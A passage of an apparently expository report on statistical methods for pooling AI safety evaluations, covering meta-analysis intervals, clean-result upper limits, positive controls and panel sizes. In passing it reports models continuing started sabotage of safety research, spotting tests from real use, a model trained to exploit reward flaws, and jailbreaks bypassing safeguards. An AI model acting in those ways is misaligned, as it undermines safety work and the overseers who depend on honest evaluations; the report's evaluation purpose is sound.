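The arithmetic is correct, but the two models estimate different things, and the random-effects average is much harder to estimate. Two significant trials are good evidence that the drug worked in those two trials. The random-effects interval is for the average over all the trials that someone might have run, and two trials provide very little information about how much such trials vary. So a board can consistently believe that the office assistant passed both tests while having almost no idea what the average evaluator would find.

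Hartung–Knapp can also give an interval that is too narrow. If two results are nearly identical, s is nearly zero and so is the width of the interval. Evaluators A and D each found 8 leaks in 200 tasks. If the board had treated them as two independent evaluations and combined only those, it would have got 4% with an interval of zero width. A modified version, recommended by Röver and colleagues, prevents this by raising q to 1 whenever it is smaller. For A and D it gives an interval from −8% to 16%. In Röver and colleagues' simulations, the modification changed an average of 61% of intervals, and with two studies it was often far too cautious. They describe the two-study case as effectively unsolved.

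### The office assistant's interval

For the three evaluators, the deviations from the 11% mean are −7, −2 and 9 points. Their squares add up to 134. Dividing by k − 1, which is 2, gives 67, so s is 8.2 points. The interval is

11 ± 4.30 × 8.2 / √3 = 11 ± 20

or about −9% to 31%. Using the full Hartung–Knapp formula with the random-effects weights changes both ends by less than a point.

The interval includes impossible negative leak rates only because a normal distribution extends below zero. Converting the rates to log-odds, the logarithm of leaks divided by non-leaks, avoids this. The same calculation on that scale gives an interval from 1% to 48%. The lower end is now a possible leak rate, but the upper end is even further from the company's limit.

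Pooling all 600 tasks as if they came from one source gives 11% with an interval of 8.5% to 13.5%. The interval from averaging the three evaluators' results is also centred on 11% but is eight times as wide, from −9% to 31%, because it is based on three independent observations instead of 600. If each evaluator had run 20,000 tasks and found the same rates, the pooled interval would shrink to about 10.7% to 11.3%, but the wider one would stay the same.

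The narrow interval is valid if the conclusion covers only the studies at hand. Bender and colleagues describe a third model for this case, known as fixed effects, in which each study has its own true effect. Applied to the office assistant, it gives the average of the leak rates in these three tests, with almost exactly the same interval as pooling, 8.6% to 13.4%. A board could use that figure if it had decided beforehand that an equal mix of A's, B's and C's simulated users represents the company's customers, but not as an estimate of what evaluators in general would find.

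### What the next evaluator might find

A board may care less about the average evaluator than about the next one, whose report could contradict the published figure. The right tool for that is a prediction interval, which aims to contain the true rate that a new, comparable evaluation would be measuring. Noma and Schwarzer (2026), in *Frequentist prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis via confidence-distribution propagation*, give the usual formula:

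mean ± t × √(SE² + τ²)

SE is the standard error of the mean, and t now has k − 2 degrees of freedom. More evaluations shrink SE towards zero but do not reduce τ, so the real differences between evaluators limit how narrow a prediction interval can get.

With three evaluators there is one degree of freedom, and the formula gives −93% to 114%. With two it gives no interval. A variant with k − 1 degrees of freedom gives −24% to 46% for the office assistant, which is still too wide to be useful. The prediction interval becomes informative only with more evaluators. If ten evaluators produced the same mean and τ were 7 points, the interval for the mean would run from about 6% to 16%, and the prediction interval from about −6% to 28%. The board would know the average fairly well but would still have to warn readers that the next evaluator could reasonably find leaks in a quarter of tasks or in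 almost none.

Noma and Schwarzer show how the two intervals can lead to different conclusions. In six trials of intravenous iron for heart failure, the average effect was beneficial, but every prediction interval they calculated left open the possibility that a future trial would show harm or no effect. In six comparisons of blood thinners with a control for preventing stroke, the prediction intervals included only beneficial effects.

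Like DerSimonian–Laird, the usual prediction interval wrongly treats the estimated τ as exact. Partlett and Riley found that when the variance between studies equalled the sampling variance, 95% prediction intervals from five to ten equally large studies contained the new effect only 88% to 93% of the time. They advised caution until someone found a more reliable method, and Noma and Schwarzer tried to develop one. Their method draws a plausible τ from the range that the data allow, then a plausible mean given that τ, then a rate for the next study, and repeats this 5,000 times. The middle 95% of the simulated rates form the interval. In simulations with four to 20 studies, its coverage was generally at least as good as that of the best existing method, with modestly wider intervals, but it can't make up for the lack of data when there are only three evaluations.

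### Other ways to combine few results

Researchers keep proposing replacements, including two methods that Duan, Mathew and colleagues (2025) introduce in *Novel approaches for random-effects meta-analysis of a small number of studies*. These methods gave shorter intervals than Hartung–Knapp in some simulations with few, unequal studies, but Duan and colleagues also write that no method is universally accepted when there are few studies. Three alternatives have serious support.

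The first is to use the common-effect model anyway. Bender and colleagues suggest it as a possible default for two studies unless there are strong arguments against it, particularly if the second study repeats the first one's protocol. Their best argument is that people draw conclusions from a single study, even though τ can't be estimated from one study, so it would be odd if a second study that agreed with the first left them unable to conclude anything. Germany's Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care (IQWiG), which evaluates medical treatments, uses the model by default for pairs of studies.

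The interval assumes that the studies share one true rate. It is far too narrow if the true rates differ, and two studies can rarely show whether they differ. The statistical test for disagreement has very little power with two results, so passing it doesn't show that the rates are the same. In AI evaluations, the assumption of one shared rate is most believable when evaluators share scripts and a grader, as A and D did, but those evaluators are also the least useful as checks on each other.

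The second alternative is Bayesian. The analyst starts with a prior distribution, a description of which values of τ are plausible before seeing the results, and updates it with the data. The calculation then averages over the plausible values of τ instead of relying on one estimate. Friede and colleagues recommend a half-normal prior, the right half of a bell curve centered at zero, which makes small values of τ most likely and very large ones rare. In their simulations with two studies, this produced much shorter intervals than Hartung–Knapp, with good coverage as long as the true τ was within the range the prior treated as plausible. *Likelihood-based random-effects meta-analysis with few studies* also found that Bayesian methods mostly had better coverage than the others it tested.

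With so few data, however, the result depends heavily on the prior. For the two belatacept trials, Bender and colleagues found a significant benefit with a half-normal prior of scale 0.5 but not with one of scale 1. The choice of prior also affects the office assistant's result, though less dramatically. With a prior scale of 5 points, which gives τ about a 5% chance of exceeding 10 points, the interval for the mean is about 2% to 19%. With a scale of 10 points, it is about −2% to 23%.

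Medical researchers can base a prior for the spread between results on thousands of earlier meta-analyses, and several teams have published ready-made priors, but AI evaluators have nothing comparable. The largest safety gaps in the two Singapore–Korea rounds, 22 points and then under 4, would correspond to spreads of about 16 and 3 points, so a prior built on those two rounds could support almost any conclusion. If a board wants a Bayesian figure, it should fix the prior before it sees the results and also publish the figure under at least one wider prior.

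The third alternative, Edgington's method, avoids estimating τ. For each possible true value, it adds up the studies' p-values, which measure how surprising each result would be if that value were correct, and keeps the value if the total isn't extreme. The resulting interval widens as the results move apart. Pawel and colleagues tested the method on 1,226 pairs of studies in IQWiG's database. For every pair, the interval contained both results and stayed within the range of the two separate intervals, whereas the Hartung–Knapp interval stayed within that range for only 6.8% of pairs. But Edgington's 95% guarantee holds only when the studies share one true effect, and Pawel and colleagues want a systematic simulation study before the method becomes a standard for two studies.

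Applied to the office assistant, the various methods give these results:

| Method | How it treats τ | 95% interval for the leak rate |
|---|---|---|
| Common effect, weighted by sampling variance | Assumes zero | 5.5% to 9.7% |
| Common effect, every task counted equally | Assumes zero | 8.5% to 13.5% |
| DerSimonian–Laird | Estimates it and treats it as exact | 2.4% to 19.0% |
| Edgington | Does not estimate it | 4.1% to 19.8% |
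| Bayesian, prior scale of 5 points | Averages over mostly small values | 2% to 19% |
| Bayesian, prior scale of 10 points | Averages over a wider range | −2% to 23% |
| Hartung–Knapp | Allows for uncertainty about it | −9% to 31% |

Only the first interval lies entirely below 10%, and that is because its weights favour the evaluator that found the fewest leaks. The board should therefore choose its method before the reports arrive, as with its counting rules. Jackson, Law and colleagues (2017), in *The Hartung‐Knapp modification for random‐effects meta‐analysis*, think Hartung–Knapp may be a suitable replacement for the standard method if analysts are ready to defend it and also report the more conventional results. For the office assistant, that would mean publishing −9% to 31% as the main interval, alongside the narrower ones and an explanation of why they are narrower.

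## When evaluators find no failure, or only one

A, B and C all found leaks, so the board had rates to average. The company also claims that nobody can trick the office assistant into sending a user's password outside the company. A, B and C each attack the assistant with 100 prompts, and none of them gets a password.

The average of the three results is 0%. Because they are identical, the Hartung–Knapp interval runs from 0% to 0%, as does the interval from the simple formula. Those intervals imply that the assistant can never fail, which 300 prompts can't establish. If one prompt had obtained a password, the average would be 0.3%, which might reassure readers even though the claim would be false.

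### The upper limit after a clean result

If the assistant fails on a share p of prompts like these, it passes any one of them with probability 1 − p, and it passes n independent ones with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the failure rate at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n the limit is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand published this "rule of three" in 1983. Some surgeons were claiming zero deaths or complications, and in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended that surgeons use the rule for series of more than 30 operations.

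| Clean trials (n) | Exact upper limit | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 100% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |
| 520 | 0.57% | 0.58% |

If each prompt counts as a trial, the three teams have 300 trials without a failure, and the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 1%. If each team's campaign counts as one trial, they have only three trials, and the limit is 63%.

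The 1% limit suits a claim about prompts, such as "fewer than 2% of prompts like these obtain a password". It holds only if the teams wrote their prompts in advance and started the assistant afresh for each one. If each team wrote a different kind of prompt, the limit applies to the average across the three kinds. The rate for any one kind could be as high as 3%, because there were only 100 prompts of each kind.

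The 63% limit suits a claim about attackers, such as "most skilled attackers would fail". It is the only valid limit if each team adapted its prompts as it went, because an adaptive campaign counts as one trial. Neither limit can support the company's claim that nobody can succeed, because even if 300 campaigns all failed, one attacker in a hundred might still succeed.

A limit also doesn't cover situations that the test left out. UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* describes 297 scenarios in which a model works as a research agent inside an AI company. The institute found no unprompted sabotage by any of the four Claude models. If each scenario is one trial, the limit on each model's sabotage rate is about 1% in scenarios like these. But all four models could reliably tell the scenarios from real use when asked to, and UK AISI warns that the result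 doesn't show that models would never undermine safety work.

The result also changed with the starting conditions. When the institute gave the models a work history in which sabotage had already begun, Claude Mythos Preview actively continued it 7% of the time, compared with 4% for Sonnet 4.6 and 3% for Opus 4.6. Opus 4.7 never actively continued it.

Treating the upper limit as an estimate of the failure rate can lead to bad decisions. Suppose an old safeguard failed 5 times in 1,000 trials and a new one has passed all of its first 30. The upper limits are about 1% and 9.5%, so a board that compared them would keep the old safeguard, though the new one may well be better. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that cautious limits can backfire in this way when people use them in later calculations. It recommends using all the available information to describe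 which rates are plausible.

### What a clean result distinguishes

Kaur argues that a clean result is worth only as much as it distinguishes an unsafe system from an acceptable one. An unsafe system can pass a test by luck, and Kaur calls the probability of this false certification. It equals (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is now the unsafe system's true failure rate. For 520 prompts, the size of the widely used attack benchmark AdvBench, Kaur gives these figures:

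| True failure rate | Chance that 520 independent prompts find nothing |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% |

An AdvBench run with no failures is good evidence against a failure rate of 1 in 100 but very weak evidence against a rate of 1 in 10,000. An evaluator would need about 3,000 prompts to have less than a 5% chance of wrongly certifying a model that fails on 1 in 1,000.

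An acceptable system may fail occasionally too, so the evaluator needs two detection rates. The first, q₁, is the chance that one trial finds a failure in an unsafe system. The other, q₀, is the chance that it finds one in an acceptable system. After n clean trials, the odds that the system is unsafe change by a factor of

((1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀))ⁿ

Suppose an unsafe system fails on 1 prompt in 1,000 and an acceptable one on 1 in 2,000. The chance of no failures in 520 prompts is 59.4% for the unsafe system and 77.1% for the acceptable one, so the Bayes factor is 0.77. A board that thought the two equally likely would lower its probability that the system is unsafe from 50% to about 44%. If the rates were 1 in 100 and 1 in 200, the same result would lower it to about 7%.

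Now suppose the trials are expert campaigns, each of which breaks an unsafe system 90% of the time and an acceptable one 10% of the time. One clean campaign divides the odds that the system is unsafe by 9, and three independent ones divide them by 729. If an unsafe system fails on 1 in 1,000 prompts and an acceptable one on 1 in 2,000, an evaluator would need about 13,200 clean prompts to match those three campaigns. The campaign rates are Kaur's illustrations, not measurements of a real red team.

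Three clean campaigns can divide the odds by 729 and still leave an upper limit of 63% because the two calculations answer different questions. The upper limit uses only the three results, so it allows for a flaw that half of all campaigns would miss. The odds calculation considers only two possibilities: a system that 90% of campaigns would break and one that 10% would break. If 90% is wrong, so is the result:

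| Chance that a campaign breaks an unsafe system | Chance that it breaks an acceptable system | Three clean campaigns divide the odds by |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 729 |
| 50% | 10% | 5.8 |
| 90% | 85% | 3.4 |
| 90% | 90% | 1 |

The campaign in the last row is very good at breaking systems but breaks both kinds equally often, so its failure to break this system is no evidence either way. Kaur therefore considers the attack success rate, which red teams often publish, a poor measure of a test's value.

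The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent, and clustered prompts make a run with no failures more likely than the formula gives. Kaur's figures assume that the test prompts are representative of real use.

How far the odds must fall depends on how bad a mistake would be. Kaur's example is a regulator who considers releasing an unsafe system 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. Starting from even odds, the regulator should require evidence that divides the odds by 100. If the acceptable rate is half the unsafe rate, that takes 915 clean prompts for an unsafe rate of 1 in 100, and 92,097 for 1 in 10,000. The three campaigns would be enough, but two would divide the odds by only 81.

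The starting odds matter just as much. If the regulator initially thought the system was nine times as likely to be unsafe as acceptable, the evidence would have to divide the odds by 900, and even three clean campaigns would fall short. High starting odds of being unsafe are reasonable when the claim is that nobody can break a system's safeguards, because UK AISI reports that it has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested, and OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 describes some universal jailbreaks as likely to exist for any model. A claim about effort, such as "an expert needs more than 40 hours to break this", is easier to support. Effort also distinguishes systems, since UK AISI has measured a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart.

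### Positive controls

To measure q₁, evaluators need a positive control, a system known to have the fault. They test it in the same way as the real system and count how often they find the fault. Kaur writes that AI companies routinely build such systems but almost never publish the resulting detection rate, and that nobody can weigh a clean result without that rate.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) compares AI models with deliberately introduced flaws to laboratory mice with induced diseases. For example, researchers might train a model to misbehave only when a prompt contains a secret trigger, then check whether a safety test catches the misbehavior.

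*AuditBench* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Marks and colleagues in which four teams examined a model without being told what was wrong with it. Three teams found its hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in its training rewards. The detection rate was therefore 75%, but with only four teams the exact 95% interval runs from 19% to 99%. Suppose a campaign breaks an acceptable system 10% of the time. Three clean campaigns, meaning ones that find no failure, would then divide the odds that the system is unacceptable by 47 if the detection rate is 75%, but by only 1.4 if it is 19%. Relying on a few clean campaigns may therefore require many more campaigns against positive controls, which are systems with known flaws, to estimate the detection rate more precisely.

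The control also needs checking, because training a model to misbehave doesn't always work. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports screening thirteen AuditBench models against two preset criteria before experimenting on seven. Each model had to show its hidden behaviour on more than half of the prompts designed to trigger it. It also had to show the behaviour much more often than an unmodified model did, with the lower end of the 95% interval for the difference above 20 percentage points. The comparison guards against a test that seems to find the behaviour in every model.

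An evaluator can sometimes get a rough positive control by testing several products in the same way. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the non-profit FAR.AI ran several hundred thousand automated attack prompts against four models, looking for universal jailbreaks, which it defined as attacks that work on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject area. It found them for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each. It found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that an attacker using its tools would probably need to spend more than $14,000 to find one. These two clean results are stronger evidence because the same attacks worked on the other models, but FAR.AI still calls them "not a certificate of safety".

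Badly defended models are easy controls, though, and a method that breaks them may miss a subtle flaw in a well-defended one. The security company Penligent writes that, according to OpenAI's system card, UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing before GPT-5.6's launch. OpenAI blocked those attacks before release, so FAR.AI tested a later version. But UK AISI expected more red-teaming to uncover similar methods.

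The detection rate for an acceptable system, q₀, is harder to measure, because measuring it requires a system that everyone already agrees is acceptable. Kaur suggests using the highest plausible value, a cautious choice because it makes the clean result count for less.

Positive controls can also make a test look more sensitive than it is. A model with a planted flaw usually does not hide it, while the system under test may behave better when it recognises an evaluation. In that case q₁ is lower than the control suggests, and the clean result is weaker evidence than the formula implies.

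### When one failure settles the matter

One confirmed failure disproves a claim that something can't happen, and Kaur's odds calculation covers this case too. If a procedure has a 1% chance of producing a false finding, a reproduced failure multiplies the odds that the system is capable of the behaviour by 100. Finding no failure hardly changes those odds, because a system that rarely misbehaves would probably have passed too.

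A claim about a rate can still be true after one failure. If one of the 300 password prompts had worked, the upper limit on the failure rate would have risen from 1.0% to about 1.6%. The claim that nobody can obtain a password would be false, but a claim that fewer than 2% of such prompts work would still hold. One failure can even be evidence that the rate is low. A system that fails on 1 prompt in 100 should fail about five times in 520, and one that fails on 1 in 200 should fail two or three times. A single failure in 520 prompts therefore multiplies the odds of the lower rate against the higher one by almost seven.

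Before counting a failure, the evaluator should check that it happened. In the sabotage tests, UK AISI's staff read the cases an AI judge had flagged and found that the judge had made mistakes. A grader that wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers has a 95% chance of flagging at least one of 300 harmless answers. If the claim is that a system never fails, a single unchecked flag could lead evaluators to reject the claim even though no failure occurred.

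Checking a single reported failure should start with the transcript. If it shows the assistant emailing a password to an outsider, the failure happened, even if nobody can reproduce it. AI systems vary from run to run, and a failure that occurs in 10% of attempts has a 59% chance of not appearing in five reruns. Rerunning the attack is more useful when the record is incomplete or the test environment may have been faulty, and it also roughly shows how often the failure occurs.

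The failure must also be one that the claim rules out. In June 2026, Amazon researchers got Claude Fable 5 past its safeguards and had it identify software vulnerabilities. After learning of their report, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5. Anthropic said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, so the method gave attackers nothing new. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but it was right to distinguish bypassing safeguards from giving attackers a new ability. The Amazon report refuted any claim that nobody could bypass the safeguards, but it did not settle whether the model gave attackers a new ability. Anthropic has since proposed grading jailbreaks by how much capability they add, how many tasks they work for, how easily someone can turn them into an attack and how easy they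 are to find.

Developers often try to fix a failure soon after evaluators report it. The evaluators' result then applies to an older version, and the fix may not work. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, UK AISI's experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but UK AISI couldn't check the final ones because the version it received had a configuration problem. OpenAI's other outside red teams found that the launch version blocked all the serious jailbreaks they had verified. This is much stronger evidence that OpenAI fixed the known failures than that no others exist.

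### Mean, minimum or product

Evaluators sometimes summarise their findings as safety scores, and a board may want to merge those too. Suppose two evaluators give a system 0.9 out of 1, and a third, who found an easy attack, gives it 0.1. The mean is 0.63, the minimum is 0.1 and the product is 0.08. If an attacker can choose the easy attack, the mean makes the system look much safer than it is.

Ghanem and Al-Bander compared these rules on all 64 combinations of grades from their three-part audit scale. For each combination, they calculated the chance that the audit would catch and report each of four kinds of fault, and took the lowest chance as the audit's true assurance, since an adversary would choose the fault hardest to catch. They then rescaled everything to run from 0 to 1.

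| Rule | Rank correlation with true assurance | Overstates assurance | Understates assurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.68 | 92.2% of cases | 4.7% |
| Minimum | 0.69 | 26.6% | 23.4% |
| Product | 0.71 | 15.6% | 34.4% |

A rank correlation of 1 means that a rule put the audits in the right order. The rules are almost equally good at this, so a board that only wants to know which of two audits is stronger could use any of them. But the mean nearly always overstates assurance, typically by about a third of the scale. For example, an auditor who is appointed by a regulator and uses entirely separate technology, but relies on logs the provider can alter, gets grades of 3, 3 and 1. After rescaling, the mean is 0.78, while the minimum and the product are both 0.33. The true assurance in the model is zero, because some faults would leave no trace in those logs.

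The figures come from detection rates that Ghanem and Al-Bander chose. When they gave self-reviews a small chance of reporting a fault, instead of none, the mean ranked the audits better than the minimum did (0.68 to 0.58). They also combined three properties of one audit, whereas a board would combine several evaluators' scores for one system. The reasoning carries over only where one weak point is enough to cause the harm, as with jailbreaks. For the office assistant's ordinary leak rate, taking the worst result would mean publishing C's 20% as if every user were as persistent as C's.

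The minimum and the product also tend to fall as more evaluators are added. If ten evaluators all give a system 0.9, the product is 0.35, even though they all agree. The minimum stays at 0.9, but when scores vary by chance, the lowest of ten will usually be lower than the lowest of three. One faulty grader can also determine the minimum. For a claim that something never happens, it is usually best to report the worst result that holds up when the transcripts are checked, along with who found it and how many others looked.

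### The office assistant under attack

The board asks for a positive control before it relies on the three clean password campaigns. The company builds a copy of the assistant that reveals passwords when the request arrives in a forwarded calendar invitation. A, B and C each attack the copy without knowing what is wrong with it. A and C find the flaw, and B doesn't. The measured detection rate is two in three, with an exact 95% confidence interval of 9% to 99%, so the board can't tell whether the clean campaigns were strong evidence or almost none.

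C then runs a second campaign on the real assistant, with new staff and nothing carried over from the first. This time the assistant emails a password to an outside address. C's staff confirm it in the transcript, and B reproduces the attack. The claim that nobody can obtain a password is therefore false, even though three campaigns found no failure.

The company proposes a new claim that fewer than one in ten expert campaigns obtains a password. One of the four campaigns has succeeded, and the exact 95% interval for the success rate runs from 0.6% to 81%, so the new claim could be true or badly wrong. If the company fixes the flaw first, no campaign will have tested the repaired version, and the earlier leak results will carry over only if the fix could not plausibly have affected them.

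## Working out how many evaluations are needed

The board still doesn't know the office assistant's average leak rate to within 20 points, or how likely an expert is to get a password out of it. More evaluations would help with both, but how many the board needs depends on what it wants to learn. Estimating a rate, ranking several systems and finding hidden flaws each need a different calculation, and the answers can differ widely.

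### Estimating a rate

The board starts by choosing a margin, the largest error it can accept in the average. It then looks for the smallest k that satisfies

t × s / √k ≤ margin

This is the half-width of the Hartung–Knapp interval, where s is the standard deviation of the evaluators' results. Because t also depends on k, the quickest way to solve for k is to try successive values in a spreadsheet. The office assistant's three results have a standard deviation of 8.2 points. At that value, a margin of 5 points needs 13 evaluators, since 12 give ±5.2.

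| Margin | Spread of 3 points | Spread of 8.2 points | Spread of 16 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±10 points | 3 | 6 | 13 |
| ±5 points | 4 | 13 | 42 |
| ±3 points | 7 | 32 | 112 |

The largest safety gaps in the two rounds of the Singapore–Korea tests imply spreads of roughly 3 and 16 points. For a margin of 5 points, a board would commission four evaluations if it planned from the round with the smaller spread, and 42 if it planned from the other.

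Even if the true spread were exactly 8.2 points, 13 evaluators would reach the margin only a little more than half the time, because their results might be more scattered than expected. The board would need 18 evaluators for a 90% chance of reaching it.

The margin needed depends on how close the average is to the limit in the claim. If the average leak rate were 4%, a margin of 5 points would be enough to show that it was below 10%. The observed average is 11%, and distinguishing 11% from 10% takes a margin of about 1 point, which would require about 260 evaluators. Only a few dozen evaluation organisations exist, so no board could settle the question that way.

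Running more tasks wouldn't help much either. Chance in the choice of tasks accounts for only about 7% of the variance in the three results, so the board would still need 13 evaluators even if each ran an unlimited number of tasks.

Reducing the spread is more practical. If the company's claim specified how persistent users are and every evaluator followed that specification, the results should be closer together. Halving the spread would cut the number of evaluators needed from 13 to 6.

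Each evaluator should also repeat its own test enough times to get a stable result. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) gave 876 harmful prompts to each of four small open models, 20 times per prompt, varying the temperature and the random seed. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts got different verdicts on different tries. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single response matched the majority verdict 92.5% of the time. Larsen recommends one response per prompt when the model always picks its most likely next word, three at low temperature, and ten when an evaluator pools results across temperatures.

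For a whole audit, *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) compares averages of one to nine runs with the average of all ten. On a scale of 0 to 100, a single run typically differed from the ten-run average by 8.3 points, and a nine-run average differed by 0.9 points. The 0.9 understates the error because the ten-run average includes those same nine runs. Averaging nine independent runs would cut the typical error to a third of a single run's, or about 3 points.

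### Ranking several systems

A board choosing between products may need only a ranking that a different group of evaluators would probably reproduce, not an exact failure rate for each product.

Suppose that each evaluator scores every system. The scores vary partly because the systems really differ and partly because of the evaluators' errors. Call the share of the variance that comes from real differences r, so that the errors account for 1 − r. If the evaluators' errors are independent, averaging k of them leaves the real differences alone and divides the error variance by k. The reliability of the average, R, is the share of its variance that comes from real differences:

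R = r / (r + (1 − r)/k) = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

This is the Spearman–Brown formula, which Charles Spearman and William Brown published separately in 1910. Multiplying out gives R(1 − r) = kr(1 − R), so

k = R(1 − r) / (r(1 − R))

The results, rounded up to whole evaluators, are:

| Target reliability (R) | r = 0.2 | r = 0.4 | r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 16 | 6 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 36 | 14 | 6 |

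With a reliability of 0.8, the average scores from two separate panels of the same size would have a correlation of about 0.8. The 0.8 target is a convention. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) proposes a minimum of 0.70 for safety scoring and 0.80 for scores that decide whether a company can release a system. Those thresholds are stricter than the ones in the table because they apply to agreement between individual raters, not to the reliability of their average score.

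Experts can agree much less than that. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) reports an r of 0.269 for three experts who rated AI responses about mental health. By the formula, 11 such experts are needed for a reliability of 0.8. For one safety-related factor, boundaries and ethical disclaimers, r was 0.087, so 42 are needed. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita and Welty, 2026) reports that evaluators usually collect only three to five ratings per item. With that many ratings, the reliability for the mental-health experts would be between 0.52 and 0.65. But these experts disagreed partly because they held different views of what an AI should do for a patient. Averaging 11 of them would give a stable compromise between those views, which may not be what a board wants to know.

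The formula assumes that evaluators are interchangeable and make independent errors. When they share errors, it underestimates how many are needed, as Anand (2026) shows in *Ask Which, Not How Good*. In that study, nine AI judges scored the answers of 42 systems on several public benchmarks. The Spearman–Brown column below is calculated from the reliability one judge would have on 30 questions, and the last column gives Anand's own estimate, which separates the sources of error.

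| Benchmark | Reliability of one judge | Judges for R = 0.8, Spearman–Brown | Judges for R = 0.8, Anand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard | 0.737 | 2 | 2 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.542 | 4 | 7 |
| MT-Bench | 0.463 | 5 | 25 |

On each benchmark, all the judges scored answers to the same questions. If those questions happened to suit some systems, every judge's scores would favour those systems, and adding judges wouldn't correct it. Adding questions has a limit too, because some judges consistently prefer some systems. With all nine judges in the analysis, a single judge on MT-Bench could not exceed a reliability of 0.60, however many questions it marked.

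Anand's nine judges included a deliberately weak model, an outdated one and a duplicate. With only the six current judges, MT-Bench needs five judges instead of 25. The estimate therefore depends on which evaluators could have been on the panel, so a board should say which ones it would have accepted.

Changing the scoring method can help more than adding judges. On matched material, replacing a generic scoring guide with MT-Bench's own cut the number of judges needed from 18 to 3. When Anand's judges compared two answers side by side instead of scoring each one, one judge was enough. But in these comparisons, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first, so evaluators should show each pair in both orders.

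The value of r also depends on which systems are compared. It is high when some are plainly worse and low when all are similar, so a panel large enough to tell a good system from a bad one may be far too small to tell two good ones apart. In Anand's data, real differences between ten leading models accounted for only 1.9% to 4.2% of the variance in scores on three of the four question sets.

### Agreement is not always good news

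The agreement r is easy to confuse with ρ, the shared-error correlation that determines the effective number of evaluations. Both run from 0 to 1 and have similar formulas, but a high r is good and a high ρ is bad.

Two measurements of 0.39 show the difference between r and ρ. *PainterBench* (2026), a benchmark of drawings by AI models, used the Spearman–Brown formula to decide how many people should rate each drawing. In an earlier collection of 11,075 drawings, two raters' creativity scores for the same drawing had an expected correlation (r) of 0.39, so the average of eight raters had a reliability of 0.84. The mistakes of Kohli's nine AI judges had an average correlation (ρ) of 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to about two independent judges.

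Kohli could measure ρ because the correct answers were known. In most safety evaluations they aren't, and the correlation between two evaluators' scores reflects both real differences between systems and shared mistakes. Suppose that real differences account for 40% of the variance in scores, errors that all the evaluators share for 20%, and each evaluator's own errors for 40%. Any two evaluators' scores would then correlate at 0.6. A board that took this as r would calculate a reliability of 0.82 for three evaluators. The true figure is 0.55, and adding more evaluators could never raise it above 0.67.

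A board should check whether evaluators shared tasks or graders before concluding from their close agreement that it needs only a few of them. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) treats its Spearman–Brown figure for five AI judges as an upper bound for the related reason that judges from different companies are not interchangeable.

### Finding flaws

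Suppose a flaw exists and each team that looks for it has a chance d of finding it. If the teams search independently, the chance that all k of them miss it is

(1 − d)^k

If each team has a 50% chance of finding any given flaw (d = 0.5), three teams together miss 12.5% of flaws and five miss about 3%. But some flaws are harder to find than others. Suppose half are easy, with a 90% chance that a team finds each one, and half are hard, with a 10% chance. The average chance is still 50%, but three teams together now miss (0.1³ + 0.9³)/2, or 36.5%, of flaws.

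| Teams | Flaws missed if d is 50% for all | Flaws missed if d is 90% for half and 10% for half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 36.5% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 29.5% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 17.4% |
| 20 | almost none | 6.1% |

In the mixed case, getting down to 12.5% takes 14 teams instead of three. The first few teams find nearly all the easy flaws, and later teams mostly find the same ones again.

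Usability researchers, who test software by watching people use it, worked on this problem long before AI evaluators did. Nielsen and Landauer (1993), in *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems*, fitted this kind of formula to 11 studies. The average chance that one tester found a given problem was 0.31, so five testers would find about 84% of the problems. But that chance ranged from 0.12 to 0.58 across studies, so five testers would find between 47% and 99% of the problems, depending on the study.

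The teams' own lists of flaws provide a rough estimate of d. If one team finds 10 flaws on average and two teams together find 16 different ones, Nielsen and Landauer's method gives

d = 2 − 16/10 = 0.4

and a total of 10/0.4, or 25 flaws, of which nine remain. They warn that such estimates vary widely with only two or three testers and become reasonably tight with about six. If the flaws differ in difficulty, the estimate of what remains will usually be too low.

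The share of problems found depends on which testers take part as well as how many. *Beyond the five-user assumption* (2003) describes a test with 60 users, from whom the researchers drew random groups. Some groups of five found 99% of the problems and others found 55%. The worst group of ten found 80%, and the worst group of 20 found 95%.

AI testers vary at least as much. Erdem (2026), in *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, had four AI models attack the same deliberately insecure server 100 times each. The best model fully exploited it in 85 runs and the worst in 25. If those rates held, three runs of the best model would all fail 0.3% of the time, and three runs of the worst would all fail 42% of the time. (A third model, with 61 successes, lost 39 runs to outages at its provider.)

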